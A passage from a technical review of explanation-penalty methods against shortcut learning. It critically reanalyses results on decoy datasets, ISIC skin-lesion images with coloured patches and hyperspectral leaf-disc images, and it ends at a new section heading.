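The best entry, at λ = 10, is suspicious. It gives the gradient penalty 64.1 ± 0.1 on average and 28.1 ± 0.1 for the worst group, and the main results list the same four numbers for G-DRO, a method that uses no masks and trains hardest on whichever group has the highest loss. One of the two entries is probably a copying error. It is hard to see how G-DRO could have reached 64 per cent, since every training image has a matching block and group labels give a network no reason to ignore it. But the gradient penalty scored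 far lower at λ = 5 and λ = 20, and its average stays between 48 and 50 from λ = 20 to λ = 1000, so an isolated peak at 10 with an unusually small standard deviation does not fit. If the entry belongs to G-DRO, the gradient penalty's best average in the list is 50.1.

Other entries suggest that the standard deviations understate the variation. PGD-Ex scored 67.6 per cent alone and 75.5 with a gradient penalty of λ = 0.0001, which should be too weak to affect the score. Differences of less than ten points between single methods therefore mean little on this dataset. The full combinations lead by over 20 points, which is much too large a gap to be noise.

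### Why the size of the gradient misleads

The gradient penalty and IBP-Ex reached similar accuracy, even though their median gradients on the decoy were 0.0023 and 6.7. As in the earlier example of halved logits, rescaling a network's raw scores changes all its gradients but none of its decisions. The size of the decoy gradient alone is therefore not enough to tell how often the decoy determines the answer.

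The network's response to the decoy should be compared with its response to the handwritten digit. Heo and colleagues measured a median ratio of decoy gradient to digit gradient of 0.26 for the gradient penalty and 0.05 for IBP-Ex. Together with the decoy gradients, these ratios imply a digit gradient of roughly 0.009 for the gradient-penalty network and 130 for the IBP-Ex network.

The ratio explains why a 3,000-fold difference in decoy gradients did not produce a difference in accuracy, but not why IBP-Ex, with a ratio five times smaller, scored no better. One reason may be that the measurements come from training images, whose blocks match the label. The test swaps in another digit's block, and the gradient may be quite different at the new input or between the two inputs.

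The ratio also does not reflect the direction of the gradient. Changing the colour of the block shifts all of its 392 pixels in the same way. If their gradients all have the same sign, the combined effect is about √392, or 20, times what it would typically be with random signs. Two networks with the same ratio can thus differ 20-fold in their response to a new block. Training would tend to align the signs, because every pixel of the block carries the same information. Heo and colleagues attribute the success of IBP-Ex combined with the gradient penalty to its small decoy gradient and small ratio, but they do not give the values.

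### Skin images and film reviews

Ghitu and colleagues tested their R4 methods on three planted shortcuts. Their Decoy MNIST follows the original, with a small patch in a random corner. Decoy DERM adds a coloured patch to a corner of skin images, and the patch takes up more of the image than in Decoy MNIST. Its colour matches one of two labels in training but is unrelated to the label in the test. In Decoy IMDB, which uses film reviews, every positive training review begins with the added word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". Each test review has one of the two words, chosen at random, at a random position. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy with standard deviations.

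| Method | Decoy MNIST, average | Worst group | Decoy DERM, average | Worst group | Decoy IMDB, average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 63.9 ± 1.2 | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 50.3 ± 0.0 | 48.4 ± 0.0 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 92.2 ± 0.7 | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 68.4 ± 1.7 | 68.3 ± 8.8 | 71.4 ± 2.3 | 64.7 ± 19.7 |
| Penalty on smoothed gradients | 93.3 ± 0.2 | 85.3 ± 1.9 | 71.0 ± 2.4 | 70.8 ± 7.1 | 74.0 ± 3.8 | 68.6 ± 25.3 |
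| IBP-Ex | 89.7 ± 0.5 | 83.7 ± 4.2 | 68.9 ± 1.1 | 67.5 ± 9.6 | – | – |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 93.1 ± 0.1 | 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.2 ± 0.9 | 70.1 ± 5.6 | – | – |
| Rand-R4 | 93.3 ± 0.2 | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 71.1 ± 1.2 | 69.5 ± 0.4 | 78.2 ± 3.6 | 74.0 ± 5.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 93.5 ± 0.2 | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 72.3 ± 0.6 | 70.5 ± 1.3 | 86.8 ± 2.7 | 83.0 ± 12.3 |
| Cert-R4 | 97.0 ± 0.1 | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 78.2 ± 0.6 | 78.1 ± 4.9 | – | – |

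Cert-R4, which bounds the masked gradient over a whole neighbourhood of each image, leads clearly on both image datasets. The other corrected networks are within about 4 points of one another in average accuracy on those datasets. None of the three datasets comes with the accuracy of a network trained without decoys, so the 78 per cent on Decoy DERM could be full recovery on a hard problem or only half of the lost accuracy recovered.

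The worst-group figures on Decoy DERM overstate how well the worst group does in a typical single run. The gradient penalty's 68.3 per cent must be the lower of the groups' own means across runs, not the mean of each run's worst group. In any single run, the worst group cannot beat the average, so if 68.3 were the mean of each run's worst group, that group would have been almost equal to the average of 68.4 in every run. It could not then have varied by 8.8 points while the average varied by 1.7. If the groups are the two labels, one rises when the other falls, and the typical worst group in a single run is nearer 61 per cent under the gradient penalty and about 74 rather than 78 under Cert-R4. Cert-R4 still does better, but a user who trains one network should expect the lower numbers.

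On the film reviews, the unpenalized network's average of 50.0 and worst group of 0.1 have two possible explanations. If the groups combine label and word, the network relied on the word and was right only when it matched the label. If the groups are the labels alone, the network predicted the same label for almost every review. This could happen because the word always came first in training, and a network that relied only on that position would find nothing useful in most test reviews. In that case, the test would change both the word's match with the label and its position, so part of each method's gain could come from handling the new position. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain because the worst-group results for most of the corrected networks have standard deviations of 12 to 25 points.

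### The part that weight decay plays

On Decoy MNIST, Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of training images that had masks while keeping everything else fixed. The accuracy of the older methods and of Adv-R4 did not change, but it fell quickly when they moved weight decay away from its tuned value. Cert-R4, the only method that did well without weight decay, collapsed when no training images had masks. If the accuracy of the other methods really stayed level even without masks, the masks contributed nothing to it.

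The unpenalized network in the table was trained without weight decay, whereas the network with the gradient penalty used it. The 28-point gain, from 63.9 to 92.2 per cent, therefore cannot be attributed to the masks alone. An unpenalized network with the same weight decay would have shown how much of the gain came from the masks. Ghitu and colleagues suggest that in many earlier methods weight decay may be what controls reliance on the shortcut, or is at least indispensable.

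Their main experiment on scarce masks is hard to interpret for the same reason. To isolate the effect of the masks, they reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masked images, and the accuracy of the gradient penalty and IBP-Ex dropped rapidly. The weaker weight decay probably caused the drop, since these methods lost no accuracy with few masks when weight decay stayed fixed. On Decoy DERM, the harder task, most methods did lose slightly more accuracy with fewer masks, so masks mattered somewhat more there.

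Ghitu and colleagues also computed a guaranteed range for the gradient on the masked pixels as these pixels vary, and took a narrow range as a sign of success. On Decoy DERM, the gradient penalty reduced the average width only from 6,742 for the unpenalized network to 5,763, while accuracy rose by 18 points. The range even became wider relative to the rest of the image. Cert-R4 had a width of 1.3, but it minimizes this kind of range during training, so the low width is not independent evidence, unlike the accuracy on the shifted test.

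### What makes a planted shortcut hard to remove

In all three of Ross and colleagues' datasets, the confounder always occupies the same inputs, which contain nothing else the network needs. The network can therefore disconnect those inputs for every image. In the half-image version, every pixel holds handwriting in about half of the images, so the network must work out which half of each image to ignore. Dembinsky and colleagues' clothing images pose a similar problem because the masks cover everything outside the garment, and its outline is different in every image.

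The gradient penalty also depends on the size of the masked region. Suppose a network's score rises by *S* when the whole region becomes one unit brighter, and the region's *n* pixels contribute equally. Each pixel has a gradient of *S*/*n*, and the squares add up to *S*²/*n*. For a swatch of 16 pixels the penalty is *S*²/16, and for half an MNIST image it is *S*²/392, about 25 times smaller for the same reliance. In a linear model the weights equal the gradients, so weight decay weakens by the same factor. This may be why weight decay was so effective against the small swatch, since a shortcut that depends on a few pixels needs large weights.

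Raising λ can compensate for the factor of 25, but the penalty then tends to make the model less sensitive to the digit too. The half-image results did not improve between λ = 20 and λ = 1000.

The decoy is also harder to give up when the legitimate features are hard to learn. Without a penalty, Friedrich and colleagues' networks lost 20 points on digits and 31 on clothing. In Ross and colleagues' coloured squares, the top-row rule can hold in 24 colour arrangements and the corner rule in only 4, so the top row is probably harder to learn. When they penalized the corners, the network was less accurate than the unpenalized one until it had enough training examples. When the masks instead penalized everything except the corners, the network reached 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, against almost 10,000 without masks.

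In most of these datasets, the decoy matches the label in every training example. Dembinsky and colleagues instead used clothing images in which a coloured square, the background or a colour cast over the whole image matches the label in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the training examples. As the match grew stronger, the unpenalized network scored higher on images like those in training and lower on images with random cues. The drop was largest for the square and the colour cast. Corrections helped mainly at the strongest correlations. They brought little improvement at weaker ones or on images without a planted cue, where there was little to correct.

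This partly explains why explanation penalties helped so little on average in their study, by at most 1.6 points. The average includes many settings in which the unpenalized network had hardly used the cue. It is not the whole explanation, because training on copies that show only the garment did better at the strong correlations too, for the square and the background.

Dembinsky and colleagues' results also limit what one can infer from the success of combined methods on the half-image decoy. They combined four objectives: training on the garment alone, discouraging confidence when the garment is missing, penalizing attribution outside the garment, and matching the attribution map to the garment's outline. The combination helped in some settings with the coloured square, but it often lost the gains of its best component and reduced accuracy more on images like those in training. They tuned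 each objective separately and did not search for weights suited to the combination. Heo and colleagues combined a perturbation loss with a single penalty, and in their tests any λ from 0.1 to 1.5 gave at least 95 per cent.

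## Coloured patches in skin-lesion images

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a public archive of skin-lesion photographs that researchers use to train classifiers to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Many photographs show coloured patches beside the lesion. Rieger and colleagues call them band-aids, while Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, describe them as colour calibration charts. In the copy Nauta and colleagues downloaded, 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46 per cent) have a patch, and none of the 2,506 malignant images does.

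The archive has no images of a cancer with a patch beside it, so the rule "a patch means benign" has no exceptions there. A doctor who photographs a lesion before it is diagnosed could easily produce such an image.

A missing patch is also evidence of cancer. All of the malignant images lack a patch, compared with 54 per cent of the benign ones, so a network that uses patches multiplies the odds of cancer by 1/0.54, or about 1.9, when there is no patch. This raises a 35 per cent chance of malignancy to 50 per cent. Such a network calls more unpatched benign lesions malignant than a network that ignores patches. The existing images can be used to measure this harm, but not how many cancers the network would miss beside a patch, because none of the malignant images has one.

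The masks have the same gap. Malignant images have no patches to mask, so the gradient penalty on them is always zero. Perturbation methods such as PGD-Ex change patches only on benign images, and they train the network to answer "benign" however the patch looks. A network can satisfy both the gradient penalty and the perturbation training while still using a patch detector that always pushes the answer towards "benign", as long as small changes to the pixels of a training patch don't change the network's output. If a perturbation removes the patch, the network can still get the answer right from the lesion. The training data never requires the network to recognize a cancer beside a patch.

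### Ranking lesions with and without patched images

Rieger and colleagues ran the first test of explanation penalties on these images. They retrained only the fully connected layers of VGG16, an image network already trained on ImageNet, with equal weight on the two classes. They reported AUROC and F1, which combines precision (the share of "malignant" predictions that are right) with sensitivity (the share of cancers the network finds). The table gives means over three runs, for the unpatched test images alone and for all test images.

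| Training | AUROC, unpatched | F1, unpatched | AUROC, all | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized, no patched images in training | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Unpenalized, all training images | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP's lead over the unpenalized network is small but larger than the variation between runs, which was below 0.006 for AUROC and 0.012 for F1. It also did slightly better than the network that never saw a patch in training. Removing the shortcut cannot explain that part of the gain, since the other network never learned it. CDEP may have benefited from the extra examples of benign lesions in the patched images.

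Neither test set could show the serious failure. On the unpatched images, a patch detector has no patches to detect, so it affects all the scores alike and doesn't change their order. On the full set, a patch detector helps the network because every patch is beside a benign lesion. F1 is even less informative here because it does not count benign lesions that the network classifies correctly. The unpenalized network correctly classified thousands of patched images as benign, but adding them to the test set left its F1 at 0.56.

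Rieger and colleagues concluded from the gradient penalty's poor results that it hinders the learning of relevant features. But memory limits restricted them to batches of 16, a higher learning rate made the loss diverge, and they could not try a wide range of settings. When Heo and colleagues tuned the gradient penalty over four strengths and four levels of weight decay, it performed about as well as CDEP. Heo and colleagues used a small network without pretraining, which they suggest is one reason CDEP did worse than in its original evaluation.

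### Accuracy by group

Heo and colleagues reported accuracy separately for the three groups that exist. The table gives percentages with standard deviations over three runs. The worst-group column is the average of each run's lowest group accuracy. The last column is the mean accuracy of the two unpatched groups, calculated from the group figures.

| Method | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant | Worst group | Mean of unpatched groups |
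|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 55.9 ± 2.3 | 96.5 ± 2.4 | 79.6 ± 6.6 | 55.9 ± 2.3 | 67.8 |
| G-DRO | 72.4 ± 4.0 | 63.2 ± 14.8 | 64.1 ± 5.6 | 58.5 ± 10.7 | 68.3 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 ± 4.8 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 63.2 ± 11.3 | 60.2 ± 7.4 | 65.2 |
| CDEP | 72.1 ± 5.4 | 98.9 ± 0.7 | 62.2 ± 4.7 | 60.9 ± 3.0 | 67.2 |
| Avg-Ex | 62.3 ± 11.7 | 97.8 ± 0.8 | 71.0 ± 16.7 | 55.2 ± 6.6 | 66.7 |
| PGD-Ex | 65.4 ± 5.4 | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 71.7 ± 6.7 | 64.4 ± 4.3 | 68.6 |
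| IBP-Ex | 68.4 ± 3.4 | 98.5 ± 1.0 | 67.7 ± 4.8 | 64.2 ± 1.2 | 68.1 |
| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | 69.6 ± 2.8 | 98.8 ± 0.6 | 70.4 ± 4.1 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 70.0 |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 66.6 ± 3.1 | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 4.7 | 65.2 ± 1.8 | 67.8 |

The gradient penalty reduced false alarms on unpatched benign lesions, the unpenalized network's worst group, from 44 to 33 out of 100, but it increased missed cancers from 20 to 37 out of 100. CDEP had a similar effect. This could easily make the network worse for screening overall, although the missed-cancer figures vary a lot between runs.

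Heo and colleagues interpret the smaller difference between the unpatched benign and malignant groups as a sign that the networks depend less on the patch, at least for the combined methods. This fits the calculation above. A network that stops treating a missing patch as evidence of cancer will classify more unpatched images as benign. But so will any network with a stricter threshold for classifying an image as malignant, whether or not it uses the patch.

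The last column suggests that the second explanation could account for most of the gains. All the methods score between 65 and 70 per cent there, so they barely improved the networks' ability to tell the two unpatched groups apart. If the unpenalized network's scores for these two groups follow bell curves of equal width, moving its threshold until it was equally accurate on both would give about 69 per cent on each, which matches the best worst-group result in the table. The network would still detect patches exactly as before, so worst-group accuracy over the three existing groups can improve a great deal without any change to the shortcut.

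The same study seems to calculate average accuracy in two ways. For most methods, the reported average is the mean of the three groups, so the easy patched images make up a third of it. The figures for CDEP (73.4) and IBP-Ex (75.1) instead match the result of pooling all the benign images and then averaging over the two labels. With the three-group calculation, they would be 77.7 and 78.2, compared with 77.3 for the unpenalized network. CDEP's apparent loss of average accuracy therefore seems to come from the difference in calculation.

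### Whether patched lesions are easier anyway

The network trained with the gradient penalty was still 32 points more accurate on patched benign images than on unpatched ones, compared with a gap of 41 points for the unpenalized network. This could mean that the penalized network still relied heavily on the patch. But Heo and colleagues point out that the patched images are consistently at a lower scale, and suspect that they are easier to classify even without the patch.

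The first row of the CDEP results supports them. AUROC on the full test set is the average of the AUROCs against unpatched and patched benign lesions, weighted by the number of each. For the network trained without patched images, 0.54 × 0.88 + 0.46*x* = 0.93, where *x* is the AUROC against patched benign lesions. This makes *x* about 0.99, give or take 0.02 for rounding, so the network could separate patched benign lesions from cancers almost perfectly without having been trained on patches.

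The G-DRO result suggests the opposite, since its network was less accurate on patched benign images than on unpatched ones. But G-DRO can lower accuracy on an easy group to raise it on a hard one, and its accuracy on patched images varied by almost 15 points between runs.

A network without the shortcut could therefore show a large gap between patched and unpatched images. Measuring the network's dependence on the patch requires editing the images.

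### Removing the patch

Heo and colleagues replaced each patch in the benign images with a mean colour, so that it looked like background skin, and then remeasured the accuracy of three of their trained networks.

| Method | With patch | Patch replaced | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-Ex | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 62.2 ± 17.0 | 36.8 |
| IBP-Ex | 98.5 ± 1.0 | 81.6 ± 16.5 | 16.9 |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 82.5 ± 9.5 | 17.1 |

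With three runs and such large deviations, the 19-point difference between PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex has a standard error of about 14 points, so their ranking is uncertain. All three drops are large, and unless the replacement colour caused them, none of these methods removed the dependence on the patch.

The replacement colour may have caused part of the drop, since a smooth, uniform ellipse is unlike real skin. A control, such as filling an ellipse of the same size in unpatched images, would have helped. Heo and colleagues also did not test the unpenalized network, the gradient penalty alone or CDEP, so the results do not show whether the three methods reduced the dependence, or whether the simplest penalty did any better.

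Nauta and colleagues ran a more careful version on an unpenalized VGG16. They filled the patches by inpainting, in which a second network generates plausible pixels for a missing region. They took an inpainting network already trained on celebrity faces and trained it further on lesion photographs without patches. As a control, they inpainted random ellipses in unpatched test images. This changed the classifier's results only slightly, lowering sensitivity from 90.2 to 87.0 per cent and raising specificity, the share of benign lesions correctly called benign, from 53.7 to 55.9 per cent.

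Inpainting the real patches had a much larger effect. The estimated probability of cancer rose on 99.7 per cent of the patched benign images, by 0.27 on average, and 21 per cent of the images crossed the 0.4 threshold that Nauta and colleagues had set for "malignant". Their classifier clearly used the patch, but it still got 79 per cent of the altered images right. It was trained without a penalty, and its drop of 21 points is about as large as the drops that Heo and colleagues measured in two of their corrected networks. The networks and fills differ too much to rank the methods by these drops, but the comparison gives no reason to think that the corrected networks had stopped using the patch.

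### Pasting a patch beside a cancer

Nauta and colleagues also filled the empty group, malignant images with patches, by cutting patches out of benign images and pasting them into malignant test images. They discarded the images in which a patch covered part of the lesion, which left 361 of 492. They tested both the original classifier and one that they had retrained after inpainting every patch in the training images. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier got right.

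| Test images | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with their patch | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Benign, patch inpainted | 78.8 | 99.3 |
| Benign, never had a patch | 53.7 | 58.6 |
| Malignant, as photographed | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 19.1 | 51.2 |

The original classifier found 90 per cent of the cancers in the ordinary test set, but it missed four cancers out of five when there was a patch beside the lesion. Inpainting the area where each patch would go did not reduce detection by a similar amount, so the patches themselves caused the errors, rather than the loss of whatever they covered.

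The retrained classifier also lost 33 points, although its training images should have contained no patches. By this comparison, the shortcut accounts for roughly half of the original classifier's 70-point drop. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the pasted patches are unfamiliar to the retrained classifier and make its predictions unreliable. Alternatively, the segmentation may have missed some patches, leaving them in the training set, all beside benign lesions. If a network that never learned the shortcut misses about half of the cancers when a patch appears beside them, an explanation penalty that removed the shortcut completely might not prevent such errors.

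The retrained classifier's results on benign images also bear on whether patched lesions are easier to classify. It correctly classified 99.3 per cent of the lesions that once had a patch but only 58.6 per cent of those that never did. Nauta and colleagues suggest that inpainting may have become a new confounder, since only benign training images contained inpainted regions, but they saw little evidence of it. Random inpainting moved the retrained classifier towards "benign" about twice as far as it moved the original, lowering the retrained classifier's sensitivity by 7.5 points and raising its specificity by 4.6. This effect is far too small to explain the 41-point gap.

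Nauta and colleagues did not test an explanation penalty, and Rieger and colleagues, Heo and colleagues, and Ghitu and colleagues used no malignant images with patches in their main evaluations. The most direct test on this dataset of whether the penalty removes the shortcut would be to paste patches beside cancers and run a penalized network on the resulting images. This would require only the trained networks, the masks and a control network trained on images without patches.

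### Gradient fragility and later methods

In 2025, Ghitu and colleagues repeated the comparison with another small network and added their R4 methods. They measured accuracy and, again, the average width of the guaranteed range for the masked gradient, which they call fragility.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst group | Masked-gradient fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 82.0 ± 0.1 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 0.42 |
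| Gradient penalty | 72.5 ± 0.9 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 0.0017 |
| Penalty on smoothed gradients | 86.2 ± 1.4 | 64.6 ± 10.5 | 1.0 |
| IBP-Ex | 82.8 ± 1.7 | 69.6 ± 11.7 | 1.8 |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 83.3 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Rand-R4 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 85.7 ± 1.2 | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 0.40 |
| Cert-R4 | 85.4 ± 1.3 | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 0.90 |

The gradient penalty gave the smallest fragility, about 1/250 of the unpenalized network's, but also the lowest average and worst-group accuracies of any corrected network. Ghitu and colleagues explain that the network had become insensitive to the lesion as well as the patch. Its fragility outside the masks was only about 0.002, so its gradient hardly varied anywhere in the image, which is the over-smoothing that the penalty can cause by shrinking every gradient. Rand-R4 had the best worst-group accuracy, yet its fragility was more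 than three times that of the unpenalized network. On these images, fragility did not indicate which network would perform best when patches were missing.

A threshold shift could produce a gain about as large as Rand-R4's. Ghitu and colleagues do not report accuracy for each group. If the unpenalized network got about 99 per cent of the patched benign images right, as in the other studies, its average of 82.0 and worst group of 51.7 imply about 95 per cent on the remaining group. The same bell-curve calculation as before then gives about 81 per cent on each unpatched group with a better threshold, and an average of 87. Rand-R4 scored 78 on its worst group and 87 on average. The calculation relies on an assumed accuracy and an assumed shape for the scores, so it does not prove that Rand-R4 merely moved the threshold. Sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds would settle the question.

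AUROC avoids the problem because it does not depend on a threshold. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, used it to compare nine ways of training a pretrained ResNet-50 on ISIC images. The nine include G-DRO and several methods that infer groups instead of taking them from labels, but no explanation penalty. On unpatched images, the unpenalized network scored 0.922 and the best method 0.924, with standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.002. On a subset of images with histopathology diagnoses, where all the networks did worse, the figures were 0.875 and 0.880. The corrections hardly improved the ranking of unpatched lesions, probably because a strong pretrained network had already learned what it could from them.

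Garg and colleagues' own method, a tree of classifiers, performed best in that comparison. After a first round of training, the method splits each class into an "easy" branch for images the network classified correctly and a "hard" branch for those it got wrong. Each branch has its own output, and the highest output determines the predicted class. The easy benign branch received 99.7 per cent of the patched benign images, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the patch. The hard benign branch received 47 per cent of the unpatched benign images, and its maps highlighted the lesion.

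This design lets users see the shortcut by showing which branch produced an answer, but it does not remove the shortcut. A cancer with a patch beside it would probably activate the easy benign branch strongly, though Garg and colleagues did not test such images.

### Cues that a patch mask misses

Nauta and colleagues found that some of Rieger and colleagues' masks did not cover the whole patch, so they enlarged them before inpainting. A network trained with the original masks would not be penalized for using the uncovered rim of a patch, so it could still treat the rim as a sign of "benign". This may matter little, since Ghitu and colleagues found that shrinking the masks hardly affected their R4 methods on planted patches. The colour rule that produced the masks was based on typical Caucasian skin, so on photographs of darker skin it could also mark healthy skin or part of the lesion as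 a patch.

Other confounders have no mask. Nauta and colleagues, citing the CDEP paper's supplement, report that ruler markings appear more often beside malignant lesions than benign ones. When their random inpainting happened to cover a ruler, the estimated probability of cancer fell by 0.2 or more in a few images. They also cite earlier work in which surgical markings on the skin made a classifier's diagnoses worse.

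Penalising a network for using coloured patches does not discourage it from using rulers, and it may come to rely on them more. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method, but regard it mainly as a problem of finding all the shortcuts and drawing accurate masks for them, which is a lot of work for whoever prepares the data. Results for groups defined only by the patch would not reveal the problem, because each group's average would hide errors on benign lesions with rulers beside them.

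Hair is hard to mask well, even when it is known to be a confounder, because it often lies across the lesion. A mask over the hair then also covers some of the evidence that the network needs. Ghitu and colleagues found this kind of mask error the most harmful.

A pixel mask cannot capture scale. If patched photographs are consistently at a lower scale, as Heo and colleagues observed, scale predicts "benign" even after the patch is removed. This may partly explain why patched lesions are so easy to classify for networks trained without any patched images. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that masks of the patch do not specify every spurious correlation in the dataset. Rescaling malignant photographs to match the patched benign ones would show how much the classifiers depend on scale, and it is simpler than inpainting.

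## Leaf images and other scientific imagery

Most lesion photographs have no patch beside the lesion, but in laboratory images the confounder is often whatever surrounds the specimen, so it appears in every picture. Schramowski and colleagues found this when they trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with Cercospora leaf spot. The networks were very accurate, partly because they relied on the jelly under the leaves.

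### Leaf discs on agar

The preprint *Right for the Wrong Scientific Reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) uses 2,410 images of leaf discs, 504 healthy and 1,906 infected. The researchers sprayed greenhouse plants with fungal spores, cut discs two centimetres wide from the leaves, laid them on agar (a jelly that here contained sugar) and scanned each disc daily for five days. Discs from untreated plants were the healthy group. Only about half of the infected discs show visible spots.

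The scanner was a hyperspectral camera, which records reflected light in many narrow bands, each two or three nanometres wide. Here the bands run from 380 to 1010 nanometres, into the near infrared. The RGB images consist of three of these bands from the same scans, so the two versions of the data differ in how much colour information they hold but share the same leaves, lamps and camera.

Schramowski and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two labels, averaged over five splits of the data. Without a penalty, the RGB network scored 89 per cent and the hyperspectral network 99 per cent. A network that recognized only visible spots, and recognized all of them, would classify every healthy disc correctly and about half of the infected ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 75 per cent. Both networks scored higher than that, so they must have used something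 besides visible spots.

The 99 per cent accuracy could have come from a subtle change in the leaf, but the researchers found it suspicious for such a difficult task and examined the Grad-CAM maps. The hyperspectral network's maps covered large areas of the leaf for healthy discs and the agar for infected discs, even when spots were plainly visible. The RGB network's maps highlighted the spots where there were any and often the agar where there were none. The agar did reflect light differently under healthy and infected discs, so it was a real clue in the laboratory, but it would be missing in a field, where leaves do not lie on agar.

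There are fewer independent leaves than images because each disc was scanned up to five times. The researchers kept all the scans of a disc on the same side of each split, so that a network could not score by recognizing a leaf from training. The 504 healthy images come from at least 101 discs, and a quarter of those, about 25, would be in each test set. A network that misread one healthy disc on all five days would lose about two percentage points of balanced accuracy.

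### Correcting the network

Schramowski and colleagues call their procedure explanatory interactive learning. The program picks an image, predicts its label and shows a person the heat map. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the map highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant part. The program then turns the marks into counterexamples or into a mask for the gradient-based explanation penalty, and the network trains again. On clothing images with planted grey swatches, three counterexamples per image and the penalty each raised accuracy on random swatches from 48 to 85 per cent.

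For the leaf images, the researchers used the penalty and simulated the interaction. Plant physiologists examined the uncorrected networks' predictions and maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. This one decision was enough to define a mask for every image, covering everything outside the leaf disc. The researchers trained new networks from the same starting weights, with the penalty applied to the final convolutional layer.

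The penalty's weight was chosen by eye, by looking for heat maps that seemed right. This avoids the mistake of choosing it by accuracy on confounded data. It also uses no shifted data, so any later test on shifted data is fair. But the penalty acts on the same layer that Grad-CAM uses, so a good-looking map is weak evidence that the model has stopped using the shortcut.

The hyperspectral network's new maps lay entirely on the leaf, and for infected discs they often picked out the spots that the uncorrected network had ignored. The RGB network was harder to correct. The researchers tried weights from 0.1 to 1000, but none gave acceptable maps in all five splits, and they report that they could not make this network ignore the background entirely. They attribute the difference to the corrected hyperspectral network's use of mainly wavelengths outside the RGB range, which gave it good evidence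 in the leaf. With the planted decoys, too, a shortcut was harder to remove when the legitimate features were harder to learn.

Users may care a great deal about the map, whether or not it reflects how the network works. In a separate online study, 106 people watched a simulated model learn to classify tiny black-and-white images. Everyone saw the same predictions, which became perfect by the end. One group saw no explanations, one saw explanations that came to show the correct rule, and one saw explanations that came to show a wrong rule. The third group trusted the model significantly less than either of the others. A penalty that made the map look right but left the shortcut in place would probably restore that trust without making the predictions safer.

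### The fall in accuracy

On ordinary test images, the penalty lowered the hyperspectral network's accuracy from 99 to 95 per cent and the RGB network's from 89 to 87. A single healthy disc could account for the RGB drop, and an early version of the preprint gives the RGB network's accuracy as 88 per cent both with and without the penalty.

Schramowski and colleagues call the fall in accuracy slight and point out that the corrected hyperspectral network could still classify infected discs without visible symptoms. They also list the fall as a limitation, since some data may not allow a method to remove the wrong reasons without losing accuracy, and say future work should keep the loss as small as possible. TU Darmstadt's account of the study, *Trust in AI but not blindly*, is more hopeful. It states that the corrected system may learn more slowly but will predict more reliably in the long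 run.

If the correction worked, accuracy on the ordinary test images should fall somewhat. The leaves in those images lie on the same kind of agar as the leaves in the training images, so the agar still helps to predict the label, and a network that stops using it has to do worse. On this view, the 99 per cent was never an estimate of accuracy on real crops, and losing four points does not matter. But over-smoothing would also lower accuracy, so the fall alone does not show that the correction worked.

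The same doubt applies to an experiment on photographs in the same study, in which a network learned to recognize horses by a source tag in the corner of the picture. After the correction, its maps no longer marked the tag, and accuracy over the five classes fell from 78 to 73 per cent. These figures alone don't show whether the network stopped using the tag, became worse at recognizing animals, or both.

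### Filling in the background

A test on images from outside the laboratory would have shown whether the shortcut survived training on the leaves, but no images existed without the agar. Schramowski and colleagues warned that the accuracy might not hold outside the laboratory, but all their images came from inside it. Heo and colleagues therefore overstate the earlier study when they write that it found standard models performing poorly outside the laboratory.

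They made a substitute by overwriting everything around the leaf in the test images with a constant. In one version the constant was the average of the background regions in the training images, band by band, and in the other it was the average of the whole training images. They did this only for the hyperspectral network, because the RGB network's performance was too limited. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

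| Hyperspectral test images | Unpenalized | Penalized |
|---|---|---|
| As scanned | 99 | 95 |
| Background filled with the background average | 81 | 87 |
| Background filled with the whole-image average | 50 | 82 |

The penalized network does better on both kinds of altered image, dropping 8 and 13 points while the unpenalized network drops 18 and 49. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced the network's dependence on the agar, but not that it removed it, since the penalized network's answers still change with the background. As with the replaced lesion patches, some of the remaining drop may come from the unfamiliar uniform surface.

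The unpenalized network scored 81 per cent with one fill and 50 per cent with the other. Either fill makes the background the same in every image, so a network that used only the background would give every disc the same answer and score 50 per cent. The 81 per cent therefore shows that this network could classify discs from the leaves fairly well, although its maps for infected discs pointed at the agar. It may still have had that ability when it scored 50 per cent. If a network adds up evidence from leaf and background, a constant background shifts its output for every disc by the same amount, and a large enough shift puts every disc on the same side of the threshold, however well the leaf evidence separates them. The test thus measures how far a particular fill shifts the network's outputs.

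Having a mask for every image makes a more realistic test possible. An experimenter could cut out an infected disc and paste it onto the agar from a healthy disc's image, or do the reverse. The background would then look like real agar but point to the wrong answer.

### Other methods on the same leaves

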